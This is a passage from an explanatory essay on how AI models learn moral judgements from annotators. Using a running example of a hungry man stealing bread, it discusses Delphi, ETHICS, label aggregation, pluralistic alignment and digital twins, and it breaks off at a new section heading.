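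Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism*, found that people gave more relativist answers as the culture of the person disagreeing became more distant from their own. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected that participants had assumed the distant person did not properly understand the act. When they corrected for this, most answers about harmful acts became objectivist again. They conclude that people are objectivists about harm they see as unjust. That would leave the food case unsettled, because Anna and Carla disagree about whether the man treated the shopkeeper unjustly.

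Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, obtained a very different result from 117 Americans, after explaining the philosophical positions to them and checking that they understood. Participants denied objective moral truth in 77 per cent of answers about morality in general and 89 per cent of answers about particular claims. They often said that moral truth depends on a person's culture or on the individual. The questions mostly offered four ways to deny objective truth and only two to affirm it, which may have inflated these figures. Answers still varied between claims. In disputes about whether it was horrendous to overcharge sick people for drugs, 25 per cent of answers were objectivist, compared with 12 per cent in disputes about whether an equal distribution of wealth is more just.

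Such large differences between studies may mean that the survey questions are confusing. Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, argue that most participants do not interpret the questions as researchers intend. Someone who says that "neither person is mistaken" about the loaf might mean that moral truth is relative, or only that both people have a point. Until researchers can tell these meanings apart, surveys give developers little guidance on whether users want a model to treat moral questions as having right answers.

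### What this means for choosing a target

The British are almost evenly divided in the poll over whether a starving person may steal, but that does not show that both answers are equally good. Many people on either side may be mistaken about the facts or may not have thought the question through. Both answers could be true if relativism is correct, but the poll is no evidence for relativism.

Disagreement over whether a theft is permissible does not show that one side must be correct. The two sides may be judging different acts, or the answer may vary with people's standards. The concept of need may also be too vague to settle the case, or the values at stake may have no common measure.

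If the target is descriptive, the developer can report the split without knowing its cause, though the data will be more useful if annotators also record what they assumed about the man and the shop. If the target is normative, disagreement among careful, well-informed people is a reason for the model to be less confident, but not to treat every verdict as equally plausible.

The reason people disagree matters most when a model is meant to learn idealised judgements, the ones people would make if they knew every relevant fact and had thought the matter over. If Anna and Carla disagree only because one of them is wrong about whether the food bank was open, correcting the mistake gives the model a single verdict to learn. If they would still disagree with full information and after reflection, there are two idealised verdicts, and the developer needs some other reason to choose between them.

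## Training one model on everyone's judgements

Researchers cannot collect verdicts from perfectly informed and reflective people, so they use the verdicts they can get, usually quick answers from people paid a small sum online. They choose the annotators, write the question, merge the answers into labels and train the model on those labels. Each step loses information, and the model may assign near certainty to one verdict in a case where its annotators were evenly divided.

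### From verdicts to labels

The choice of annotators can decide the label. In YouGov's October 2024 poll, 80 per cent of the youngest group accepted the starving person's theft, compared with 35 per cent of the oldest. If researchers asked three people picked at random from one of these groups and kept the majority answer, the label would be "acceptable" about 90 per cent of the time for the youngest group and about 28 per cent of the time for the oldest.

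Many annotators come from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short paid tasks. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) reports that its American workers tend to be younger, better educated, poorer and more liberal than the US population, and that a smaller share of them are non-white. If younger Americans judge a hungry thief more leniently than older Americans do, as is the case in Britain, these workers would be more lenient than the country as a whole.

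Researchers must then decide which acts to ask about and how to describe them. The largest source of Delphi's training data, a dataset called Social Chemistry, took its situations from an advice column, a collection of short stories and two Reddit forums. Paid workers read a one-sentence situation and wrote rules of thumb about it, each consisting of an act and a judgement. A worker who read about the man with the loaf could have left out his hunger and written only that it is wrong to steal.

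*A Word on Machine Ethics* doubts that anyone can say what a representative sample of moral situations would look like. It also objects that Delphi's data mix moral judgements with other kinds. For example, Delphi answers "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is presumably advice about health. An annotator who calls the theft of the loaf "bad" might mean that it is wrong, that it is illegal or that the man will probably get caught, and the label would be the same.

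Merging the answers removes the disagreement. In YouGov's later poll, 47 per cent said theft by the starving person was acceptable and 45 per cent said it was not. The majority label is "acceptable", which contradicts about 49 per cent of the people who had a view. It also leaves out the 8 per cent who gave neither answer, although being unsure may be a sensible response to a hard case.

With three annotators per case, the majority label depends largely on who happens to be picked. Three random people from this population would have a majority for "acceptable" about 52 per cent of the time and for "unacceptable" about 48 per cent. A second group of three would contradict the first about half the time, but a dataset with one label per case would not show this.

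### What training does with a split

Training can preserve a disagreement. A model that judges whether an act is acceptable calculates a probability, *q*, that the answer is "acceptable". The *cross-entropy loss* measures how poorly *q* predicts an annotator's verdict. It is −ln *q* if the annotator said "acceptable" and −ln(1 − *q*) if the annotator said "unacceptable", where ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is close to zero when the model gave a high probability to the annotator's answer, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss.

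Suppose that many people judge the same case and that a share *p* of them say "acceptable". The average loss is:

L(*q*) = −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

The slope of this curve shows where it is lowest:

dL/d*q* = −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) = (*q* − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))

The denominator of the last fraction is positive for every *q* between 0 and 1, so the slope has the same sign as *q* − *p*. The loss falls until *q* reaches *p* and rises after that, so it is lowest when the model's probability equals the share of annotators who said "acceptable".

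The table applies this to the British poll, where *p* is about 0.51. The last column shows the loss if researchers first replace every verdict with the majority label, which makes *p* equal to 1.

| Model's probability of "acceptable" | Average loss, all verdicts kept | Loss, majority label only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.93 | 1.61 |
| 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 2.26 | 0.01 |

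If the researchers keep every verdict, a model that is almost certain has more than three times the loss of one that matches the split. If they keep only the majority label, that model has the lowest loss in the table. So the same people's verdicts and the same formula can produce a model that gives the two answers even odds or one that is almost certain.

Real models rarely receive hundreds of verdicts on one case. They can still approximate how people split on a case by learning from many similar ones, as long as researchers have not already merged each case's verdicts into one.

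A model that has learned the split may still not show it to users. If the software always gives the more likely answer, it will tell Anna, Ben and Carla that the theft can be acceptable. If it picks an answer at random according to the model's probabilities, Anna and Carla may get opposite answers to the same question. The first method is slightly more accurate, matching 51 per cent of the verdicts rather than 50 per cent. A researcher who looks only at accuracy therefore cannot tell whether the model has learned the split or just the majority answer.

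A national figure can also describe everyone in the nation poorly. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of people from the youngest British group, whose figure is 80 per cent, and the oldest, whose figure is 35 per cent. A model that receives only the story minimises its loss by predicting 57.5 per cent, more than 20 points from either group's figure. If researchers include each annotator's age in the input, the model can learn a separate figure for each group. They could go further and model each annotator separately, but only if the dataset records who gave which verdict.

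Finally, the loss treats a passing doubt like a firm conviction. Suppose 90 per cent of a group are settled on "acceptable", but everyone gives their usual answer only 86 per cent of the time, as people did with one of the controversial kidney choices. The researchers would record "acceptable" 79 per cent of the time, and the model would learn that lower figure.

### ETHICS: keeping the cases people agree on

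One way to avoid contradicting many annotators is to leave out the cases that divide them. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did this in ETHICS, their 2021 dataset for testing whether language models can predict basic moral judgements. Its five parts cover justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, the commonsense part contains short scenarios written by paid workers and longer ones, of up to six paragraphs, from Reddit. In one short scenario, labelled "good", the narrator used some food with permission.

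If researchers kept a scenario only when five annotators all gave the same verdict, they would nearly always drop the case of the starving shoplifter. With the British split, five random people would agree about it only 6 per cent of the time. Whenever the researchers kept the case, it would look as though nobody disagreed.

An advantage of this method is that when nearly everyone agrees, the label fairly represents what people think, and a model that gets it wrong has probably made a mistake. Models still made many such mistakes in 2021. After further training on ETHICS, Delphi answered 95.2 per cent of the ordinary commonsense test correctly, but only 74.6 per cent of a harder version.

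But even a perfect score would not show how a model judges the food case. One model might have learned that taking food without permission is always bad, and another that any hunger makes it acceptable. Both could give the right answers about food taken with permission and food stolen for fun. To find out when each model accepts need as a justification, researchers would have to test both on the contested cases that ETHICS leaves out.

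### Delphi: 1.7 million judgements

Delphi's developers wanted a broader collection, so they combined ETHICS with other datasets to make the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains the 1.7 million judgements. According to the 2025 account of Delphi, about 1.5 million of these came from Social Chemistry, 144,000 from short stories about moral and immoral acts, 28,000 from a dataset of offensive social media posts and 21,000 from ETHICS.

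Many of the 1.7 million examples are variations on the same opinions. Social Chemistry contains 292,000 rules of thumb, from which Delphi's developers made about five times as many examples. They turned statements into questions, combined acts with the situations they came from, and varied the grammar and punctuation. They also used software to reverse rules. For instance, it turned the rule that it is kind to protect people's feelings into the statement that it is rude to do so, with a label indicating disagreement. These changes teach a model to handle different wordings, but they don't add judgements from more people.

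For the short stories, workers received a moral rule and described one act that followed it and one that broke it. The researchers labelled the first act "good" and the second "bad" without taking a vote. If the rule were "don't steal", a worker could describe a man stealing bread as the act that broke it, whether or not the worker thought the theft was wrong.

The developers started with a language model that some of them had helped train to answer questions about everyday life. They trained it on the Norm Bank for about three days. It learned to produce a class ("good", "bad" or "discretionary") and a short phrase such as "it's rude".

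Delphi matched 92.8 per cent of the labels on the main test, while GPT-4, a much more general model from OpenAI, matched 79.5 per cent without being given any examples. Jiang and colleagues take the gap as evidence that models need explicit moral teaching, but some of the gap may only reflect Delphi's practice at predicting these particular annotators. Delphi reached 86.9 per cent after training on one in every thousand examples, which suggests that it needed few of them to learn most of what the test required.

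The developers also tested Delphi on 2,160 deliberately tricky questions from users and paid workers. It chose the correct class for 84.3 per cent of them. This figure may be too high, because the correct answers were based on Delphi's own. Workers checked Delphi's phrases, and the researchers kept those the workers accepted and corrected the rest. If a question had two defensible answers, the workers might have accepted either, so whichever one Delphi gave would have been counted as correct.

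### Delphi's answers about theft from need

The 2021 account of Delphi gives several of its answers about stealing money:

| Act | Class | Phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing money | Bad | "It's wrong" |
| Stealing money if you are bored | Bad | "It's okay" |
| Stealing money if you need to buy food | Bad | "It's understandable" |
| Stealing money to feed your hungry children | Bad | "It's understandable" |

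The last two answers resemble Ben's verdict that the hungry man did wrong but does not deserve blame. Delphi did not call only bad acts "understandable", since it used the word for skipping work while sick, which it classed as "discretionary". But the answer about boredom makes it hard to conclude that Delphi had learned the difference between justification and excuse. An act cannot be both bad and okay, so the class and the phrase could contradict each other.

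Jiang and colleagues list these answers among the model's limitations. They argue that a model should not endorse theft even to feed hungry children, because it is illegal. This is an odd standard for a model meant to predict what people think, because it could correctly predict that people would excuse the theft, whatever the law says. The law also varies, as the Italian ruling on Ostriakov shows.

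In another test, Delphi confused what is usual with what is right. The researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people and checked whether Delphi affirmed every right for everyone. It failed to do so in 1.3 per cent of cases overall, but in about 6 per cent of cases involving people's economic status, such as being poor or homeless. According to the 2021 account, Delphi answered "it's not expected" when asked about poor or homeless people having adequate food. This may be true as a description of many people's lives, but as a moral judgement it would deny that the hungry man should have the food he needs.

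When the researchers added "should" to the statements, the overall failure rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Delphi had apparently learned both how things are and how people think they ought to be, and the wording affected which one it gave.

The developers tried two remedies. They first collected new verdicts on 78,131 questions that users had put to Delphi, many of them about race, gender and other social groups. Training Delphi on these verdicts reduced the failure rate on the original statements from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. They then built a system that combines Delphi's answers with ten moral principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as not killing and not causing pain. The system breaks a situation into parts, judges the parts and several paraphrases, checks these judgements for contradictions, and bases its final answer on a large set of mostly consistent judgements.

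This made the system 3.7 percentage points more accurate on questions chosen to expose Delphi's errors, and 2 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. The change would help with answers that almost everyone rejects, such as the one approving of genocide that creates jobs. It would help less with the loaf, because feeding the hungry and respecting property are both widely accepted principles, and somebody still has to decide how much weight each one gets.

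### Which morality Delphi had absorbed

Accuracy measures how often a model agrees with its annotators but not what their judgements have in common. To study this, Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlooks. Because Delphi could not rate its agreement on a scale, they reworded each statement in several ways and counted how often its answers supported the statement.

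Delphi's answers to one questionnaire gave more importance to autonomy (individual rights and freedoms) than to community (duties to a group and respect for its hierarchy) or divinity (religion and purity). In a second questionnaire, its answers ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. In a third, its answers supported every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally, but none that it can be right to harm someone for the greater good.

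Earlier studies had found much the same pattern among young, liberal and highly educated people in Western countries, and many of the training verdicts came from workers like them. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi tends to mirror the morality of its annotators. They had predicted this before running the tests, which makes the match more convincing. To show that the annotators' backgrounds caused the pattern, researchers would still have to train the same model on other people's verdicts and compare the results.

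Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi five stories, taken from research by Haidt, Koller and Dias, about offensive acts that harm nobody, such as a family eating its dead dog. They expected Delphi to accept these acts, as richer and better-educated people had tended to, but it judged all five wrong. It also condemned 11 of 16 acts that were merely odd, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. A model trained on the judgements of mostly liberal annotators can therefore be much stricter than they are, perhaps because its training data mix manners with morals.

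Delphi's answers could also be inconsistent. It rejected all the general statements in favour of harming one person to help others, but labelled it "ok" to divert a runaway streetcar to kill one worker instead of five. People are inconsistent too, but Fraser and colleagues argue that inconsistency is less acceptable in a model, quoting a critic's remark that an algorithm "isn't a person, it's a policy". A model may repeat its inconsistency to everyone who asks, which matters more than Ben judging two hungry thieves differently on a bad day.

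Merging verdicts is one likely reason why Delphi did not reflect the full range of American opinion. Early users complained that Delphi called abortion murder, and a later version called abortion acceptable. In a 2021 poll that Fraser and colleagues cite, 59 per cent of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39 per cent said it should not. Either answer would contradict tens of millions of people. Fraser and colleagues add that a majority vote may disproportionately remove the views of groups that society already disadvantages. In the food case, it could remove the views of people who have gone hungry, if only one annotator in three has ever had to skip meals for lack of money.

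### Where models match people

Chatbots learn moral judgements less directly than Delphi did, from enormous amounts of text and from further training on which responses people prefer. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examines whether chatbots reproduce human disagreement. It compares ten models' judgements with those of users of a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly.

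The researchers began with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. Models may have been trained on similar posts, so they had a model rewrite each one as an ordinary dilemma and kept only those it no longer identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma. They kept only verdicts that the poster was or was not in the wrong, and dropped the few that everyone was to blame, that nobody was, or that more information was needed.

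They then asked each model about each dilemma once for each human judgement, using a setting that lets its answers vary, and compared the model's share of "acceptable" answers with the human share. If 60 per cent of people's answers and 90 per cent of a model's were "acceptable", the gap was 0.30. The best single models, all from OpenAI, had an average gap of 0.25, and a panel combining the different models had a gap of 0.22.

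The models matched people well when at least 90 per cent of people agreed. They did worst when people were almost evenly divided, with a gap of about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.30 for the panel. If people split evenly, a gap of 0.34 means a model gives one answer about 84 per cent of the time. Even the best models often settled on a single answer to such dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

Chance accounts for part of the gap. Two samples of 32 answers from the same evenly divided population would differ by about 0.10 on average, so even a perfect model would not have scored zero. But the observed gap is three times as large, which chance cannot explain. A more likely cause is the training on preferred responses, which favours the answer raters like best and does not reward a model for matching the share of people who would give each answer.

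Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that models and people gave. They used software to identify the values mentioned in each explanation and grouped them into 60 types. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up only 35.2 per cent of theirs. Nine of the ten were the same in both lists, so the models concentrated on values that were also popular with people. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. People mentioned some other values, including child welfare, relatively more often than the models did.

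A model's narrow range of reasons could affect its verdicts on the food case. One person might defend the man out of mercy, another because he has a right to survive, and a third because the shop throws bread away every night. A model that nearly always reasons from autonomy and care may reach the same verdict as all three, but fail to match them all when a detail changes, for example if the shop stops throwing bread away.

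Giving the models the values that people tend to mention on the topic improved the match with people's judgements by 64.3 per cent, so the models could produce a wider range of verdicts than they normally did. For each answer, the researchers' method draws a set of values at random, favouring common ones, and instructs the model to reason from them. One answer about the loaf might start from compassion and the next from fairness. Telling the models to answer as forum users of various ages and genders did not help.

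The forum's users are not a representative sample of any country. They choose to comment, can read earlier replies and hear only the poster's side. The models are also older than today's. Still, the pattern suggests that testing a model mainly on cases where people agree can miss poor predictions for the food case.

### Other countries and other languages

A model trained mostly on Americans' judgements may get some foreign customs right and others wrong. Delphi correctly classed greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also classed eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean. Jiang and colleagues conclude that Delphi's cultural awareness does not extend systematically to the whole world.

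Aida Ramezani and Yang Xu tested this more broadly in 2023 by comparing the predictions of language models trained on English text with answers to the World Values Survey from 55 countries and a Pew survey from 40. The models predicted moral norms across these countries less accurately than earlier research had found for English speakers' norms. Further training on the survey answers improved the predictions across countries but made those for English speakers less accurate.

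A model's moral judgements can also depend on the language of the question. In 2024, Utkarsh Agarwal and colleagues put moral dilemmas to three models in English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili. GPT-4 was the most consistent across languages. ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 showed marked biases towards particular moral values in languages other than English, and these biases varied by language.

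Whether a model's verdict should change with the language of the question depends on what the model is for. If it is meant to reflect what people around the user think, the language is useful evidence, since someone who asks in Hindi probably lives in India. If it is meant to give the right answer, translating the question should not change its verdict on stealing a loaf. And if the model works less well in Swahili than in English, the difference may have nothing to do with Swahili speakers' moral views.

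Details about the thief can also change a verdict within one language. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares the answers five large models give immediately with those they give after reasoning at length. In one of its cases, a parent steals out of need, and three versions vary the parent's social class. When answering immediately, DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, accepted the theft if the parent was desperately poor or working-class, but not if the parent was a middle-class professional. The desperately poor parent was unemployed and had children who had not eaten for two days. The model based its verdict in that version on the parent's duty to care for them when there was no other option.

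A reader might reasonably assume that a professional has savings, or friends who could lend money, so theft is not yet the last resort that Grotius, Pufendorf and Mancilla all require it to be. The model may likewise have treated class as a clue about need. But if the professional's children are just as hungry and the parent has no other way to feed them, none of those theories supports judging the theft differently. To find out whether the model was inferring need from class, researchers would have to state each parent's savings and alternatives and check whether the verdict still changed with class.

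## Predicting what one particular person would judge

No single verdict on the loaf can match both Anna's and Carla's, but a developer could have a model predict each woman's verdict separately. The target is still descriptive, but it is one person's judgements rather than a country's. The main difficulty is a lack of data, because few people will ever answer more than a handful of questions about theft. A prediction therefore has to combine the person's own answers with other people's.

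### A weight for each feature

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) predicts what a particular person would judge, using answers from the Moral Machine. This website gives visitors 13 dilemmas per session about what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the child and two adults inside it.

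The model describes each outcome by 18 features, such as how many of the people it saves are old, young or doctors. Each visitor has a weight for every feature, which can be positive or negative. Multiplying the features by the weights and adding up the results gives the value of an outcome to that visitor. If *U* is the value of swerving minus the value of staying on course, the probability that the visitor chooses to swerve is:

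P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*))

This is the logistic function, which gives 50 per cent when the visitor values both outcomes equally and 88 per cent when *U* is 2. It never reaches 0 or 100 per cent, so it allows for people who waver.

The same arithmetic works for the food case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone with average weights for the town adds 2 for the man's hunger, subtracts 1.5 if a nearby charity was open and subtracts 1 if the shop is small. If the man takes a loaf from a small shop while the charity is open, the total is −0.5, which gives a 38 per cent chance of accepting the theft. If the charity is shut, the total is 1 and the chance is 73 per cent. Carla's weights are the same, except that she subtracts 4 for an open charity. Her chance is 5 per cent when the charity is open and 73 per cent when it is shut. Anyone who knew only her verdict in the open-charity case would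 think her much stricter about theft than she is.

Thirteen answers are too few to estimate 18 weights on their own. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that the weights of people in a group, such as a country, follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). They estimate the group's average and spread together with each member's weights, which makes the model *hierarchical*. The model starts by treating a new person as an average member of the group, then moves its estimate away from the average as the person answers questions.

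A simplified case shows how far the estimate moves. If each answer gives a direct but noisy reading of one weight, then:

estimate = (1 − *k*) × group average + *k* × average of the person's own readings

where *k* = *n* / (*n* + *r*)

Here *n* is the number of answers, and *r* is the variance of the noise in one answer divided by the variance of the weight across the group. If *r* is 4, *k* is 0.2 after one answer, 0.5 after four and 0.8 after sixteen. If Carla's answers consistently point to a weight of −4 for the open charity, the estimate for her starts at the town's average of −1.5 and moves to −2 after one answer, −2.75 after four and −3.5 after sixteen. Moral Machine answers are choices between two options, so a computer has to approximate the result, but the pattern is the same.

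When a group's members hardly differ, *r* is large and one answer barely changes the estimate. This is reasonable, because an unusual answer from someone in a nearly unanimous village is more likely to be an answering error than a sincere minority view.

The model also learns which weights go together. Kim and colleagues expect a culture that places a high value on infants to place a high value on pregnancy too, so an answer about one is evidence about the other. They tested the model on data from 10,000 visitors, using each person's first eight answers to predict the remaining five, and varied the number of people in the group from 4 to 128. The hierarchical model's accuracy kept rising as the group grew, while a version that estimated each person separately did not improve, because it could learn nothing about one person from another.

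### What one more answer can show

In YouGov's October 2024 poll, 35 per cent of Britons aged 65 and over accepted shoplifting by a starving person. If a model knows only that someone is 70, then 35 per cent is a reasonable starting estimate that they accept the food case. Suppose the person then says that parents who cannot afford baby products may steal them. Assume that this answer is nine times likelier from someone who accepts the food case than from someone who does not. Bayes' rule, the standard method of updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by that ratio:

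- odds before the answer: 35 / 65 = 0.54
- odds after the answer: 0.54 × 9 = 4.85
- probability after the answer: 4.85 / (1 + 4.85) = 0.83, or 83 per cent

The starting figure comes from the poll, but the ratio of nine is invented. To see what the opposite answer would show, suppose also that 80 per cent of people who accept the food case accept the theft of baby products, compared with about 9 per cent of everyone else. The table uses these assumptions to estimate the percentage chance that a person in YouGov's oldest or youngest group accepts the food case.

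| Age | Before any answer | After accepting theft of baby products | After rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 and over | 35 | 83 | 11 |
| 18 to 24 | 80 | 97 | 47 |

A person's judgement of one case can outweigh the 45-point difference between the age groups. An older person who accepts the parent's theft is much more likely than a younger person who rejects it to accept the starving person's theft.

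The assumptions fit YouGov's published totals. They imply that if 51 per cent of people accept the food case, about 45 per cent accept the theft of baby products, and the poll found 44 per cent. But the totals would also fit if the two answers were unconnected. The ratio would then be one, and the older person's estimate would stay at 35 per cent. Finding the real ratio, which might also vary with age, would require data on how each respondent answered both questions.

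Suppose the older person also says that people may steal food they cannot afford, and suppose this second answer is also nine times more likely from someone who accepts the food case. Multiplying the odds by nine again would raise the estimate to 98 per cent. That would be too high if both answers come from the same sympathy for people in need, because the second would then add little new evidence. A hierarchical model can allow for this by attributing both answers to the same weight.

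### Letting people correct the model

Kim and colleagues chose the features themselves. In most real cases, acts differ in many ways, and a verdict does not show which difference mattered. Carla's verdict on the loaf could mean that she values property highly, or only that she thinks the man should have asked first.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a language model list reasons for choosing either side in everyday dilemmas and condense those reasons into ten features, such as privacy, social harmony and respect for tradition. They then recruited 450 people online, who each made 20 choices. The ten named features predicted each person's choices 8.1 percentage points more accurately than ten random combinations of the numbers that represent the text.

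Some participants also saw up to three provisional conclusions about their values after each choice and could keep or remove each one. Their corrections raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points. When participants instead adjusted each conclusion on a five-point scale, the gain was 2.3 points. Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. Carla could likewise delete the conclusion that she cares mainly about property, which might prevent a wrong prediction about a starving man with nobody to ask.

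Participants in this experiment chose which action was "more ethical or understandable", a wording that combines justification with excuse. Ben thinks the man's theft was wrong but understandable, so he could give the same answer as Anna, and the model would learn that the two agree.

### Modelling each annotator

Researchers can also build individual differences into a language model. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For each concern, the annotators marked whether the tweet expressed the virtue, the corresponding vice or neither. Three to eight annotators labelled each tweet, and they often disagreed.

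Ren and colleagues compared three versions of a classifier built on BERT, an older language model that converts a text into a list of numbers. The basic version doesn't use the annotator's identity. The second adds three numbers for each annotator, which raise or lower the predicted chance that the person gives each label. The most flexible version has a separate final layer for each person, called an annotator layer, so the same words can affect the predictions differently for different people.

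The researchers tested how well each version predicted individual annotators' labels on tweets that were not in its training data. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed labels and wrongly applied ones. The basic version scored 62.6, the version with three numbers per annotator scored 66.8, and the version with separate layers scored 72.8.

Much of the first improvement may reflect how readily each annotator gives a label rather than subtler differences in moral outlook. Ren and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the learned numbers with figures based on how often each annotator used each label. The separate layers can also capture differences in how annotators respond to what a tweet says.

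The version that best predicted individual annotators was the worst at matching the merged labels when the researchers averaged its predictions for all 23 annotators. A developer who tested only against merged labels would have rejected it. It scored poorly partly because the annotators had worked on different topics, so the average included predictions for some annotators who had never labelled similar tweets. Combining individual predictions into one decision requires a separate method.

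An annotator layer needs far more data per person than a hierarchical model. These annotators labelled more than 5,000 tweets each on average, and the system cannot predict the labels of someone new without further training. Recognising the moral value a tweet expresses is also a different task from judging an act. An annotator could recognise that "let him keep the bread, he's starving" expresses care and still think the man was wrong to take it.

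### What 200 answers reveal

Liwei Jiang, first author on both accounts of Delphi, later studied how well language models predict an individual's survey answers. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) converted World Values Survey answers from 93,279 people into plain statements, such as "I feel very secure these days", to create a dataset called IndieValueCatalog. They gave language models up to 200 of a person's statements and asked them to predict that person's answers to 39 other questions. The test covered 800 people and used three different sets of 39 questions.

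The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The coarse version groups similar answers, such as "very secure" and "quite secure", while the detailed version keeps them separate. GPT-4o is an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Method | Coarse answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o, with no information about the person | 54.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4o, with demographics only | 60.3 | 40.7 |
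| GPT-4o, with 200 of the person's answers | 63.5 | 35.6 |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0 | 48.7 |
| Vote among the most similar people | 73.7 | 59.5 |
| Small model trained on survey answers | 74.7 | 60.6 |

Giving GPT-4o 200 of a person's answers made it 8.7 points more accurate on the coarse version, but it still did slightly worse than always choosing the most common answer worldwide. On the detailed version, it did better when given the person's demographics than when given the 200 answers.

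The last three methods had an advantage because they predicted a person's answer to a question using other people's answers to the same question. The vote among similar people drew on about 92,000 respondents. When the researchers limited it to 1,600, its accuracy fell to 70.4 per cent, still well above GPT-4o's. Asking many other people about the loaf, then looking at those whose other answers resemble Carla's, may therefore help to predict her verdict.

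The 200 answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about ethical values and norms from 65.5 to 77.8 per cent. Some of this gain may come from the model learning which answers are popular. Most people in every country condemn theft, for example, so a model can often predict a person's answer about theft without knowing much about that person.

Newer models do considerably better. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected data from 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which has since been revised to use Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Opus 5.5. An automated interviewer asked each participant about their life and opinions for about two hours. Participants also completed surveys, and answered the same questions again two weeks later.

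The researchers tested predictions on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and left those questions out of the information they gave the model. Always choosing the sample's most common answer was correct 59.3 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 was correct 60.4 per cent of the time with demographics alone and 72.8 per cent with the interview and survey answers. When people answered the questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time. With the interview and survey answers, the model therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between 59.3 and 79.5 per cent.

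A smaller model trained on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers did better still, at 75.2 per cent. It reached only 62.2 per cent when trained with demographics instead of the interviews and surveys. A full interview may not be necessary, since discarding 80 per cent of the transcript reduced the accuracy of interview-based predictions only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

GPT-4o did 1.5 points worse than guessing the most common answer on the World Values Survey, while Claude Opus 5.5 did 13.5 points better than that baseline on the American survey. The two tests used different surveys and different information about each person, so a better model may not explain the whole change. The American questions covered subjects such as politics, religion and family, so the result may not carry over to an unusual case of theft.

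### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a language model that uses data about a real person to answer as that person. The simulations in Park and colleagues' study are examples. Other digital twins have performed much worse.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports four studies comparing digital twins with people on word associations, judgements and decisions, personality tests, and free writing in English and Chinese. In part of the second study, several language models received the past answers of 2,058 Americans and completed 17 tasks as those people. Average accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 per cent, depending on the model. But the correlations between people's answers and their twins' answers to the same question were mostly below 0.30, and in about half the tasks they were no better than chance.

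Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because the accuracy score in this kind of test gives partial credit for near misses. Ninety per cent of Germans in the World Values Survey chose 1 out of 10 when asked how justifiable stealing property is. Twins that always chose 1 would score more than 90 per cent, but they would not show which Germans chose a higher number.

The twins also reproduced only 5 to 11 of 16 psychological effects found in the human sample. One of the 16 was omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than harm caused by doing nothing. In a scenario where about 45 per cent of people typically refuse a vaccine, twins based on five of the models refused it between 0.2 and 9.4 per cent of the time. A similar bias might lead some people to blame a hungry man for taking a loaf more than they blame a shopkeeper for refusing him one, and twins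 that lack this bias could mispredict those people's judgements.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested whether a long record of someone's answers helps a model predict that person's answers to new questions. They ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Models given a person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions had an average accuracy of 74.8 per cent, compared with 74.6 per cent for models given only 14 demographic facts and 73.4 per cent for a model given no information about the person. Random answers scored 62.9 per cent. The long record helped a little to distinguish one person from another. The average correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone.

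In *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), by contrast, twins of 500 members of a long-running German survey panel reached an accuracy of 78.8 per cent and a correlation of 0.59. One likely reason is that the study predicted answers to some of the panel's questions from answers to others, whereas Peng and colleagues' studies often used new and unfamiliar material. Zhang and Ma similarly found that past answers chosen for their relevance to a personality trait predicted it nearly as well as a person's entire record, and much better than demographics did. If this holds for moral verdicts, a few questions about baby products, charities and small shops would reveal more about Carla's view of the loaf than hundreds about her tastes and personality.

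### Why some predictions will fail

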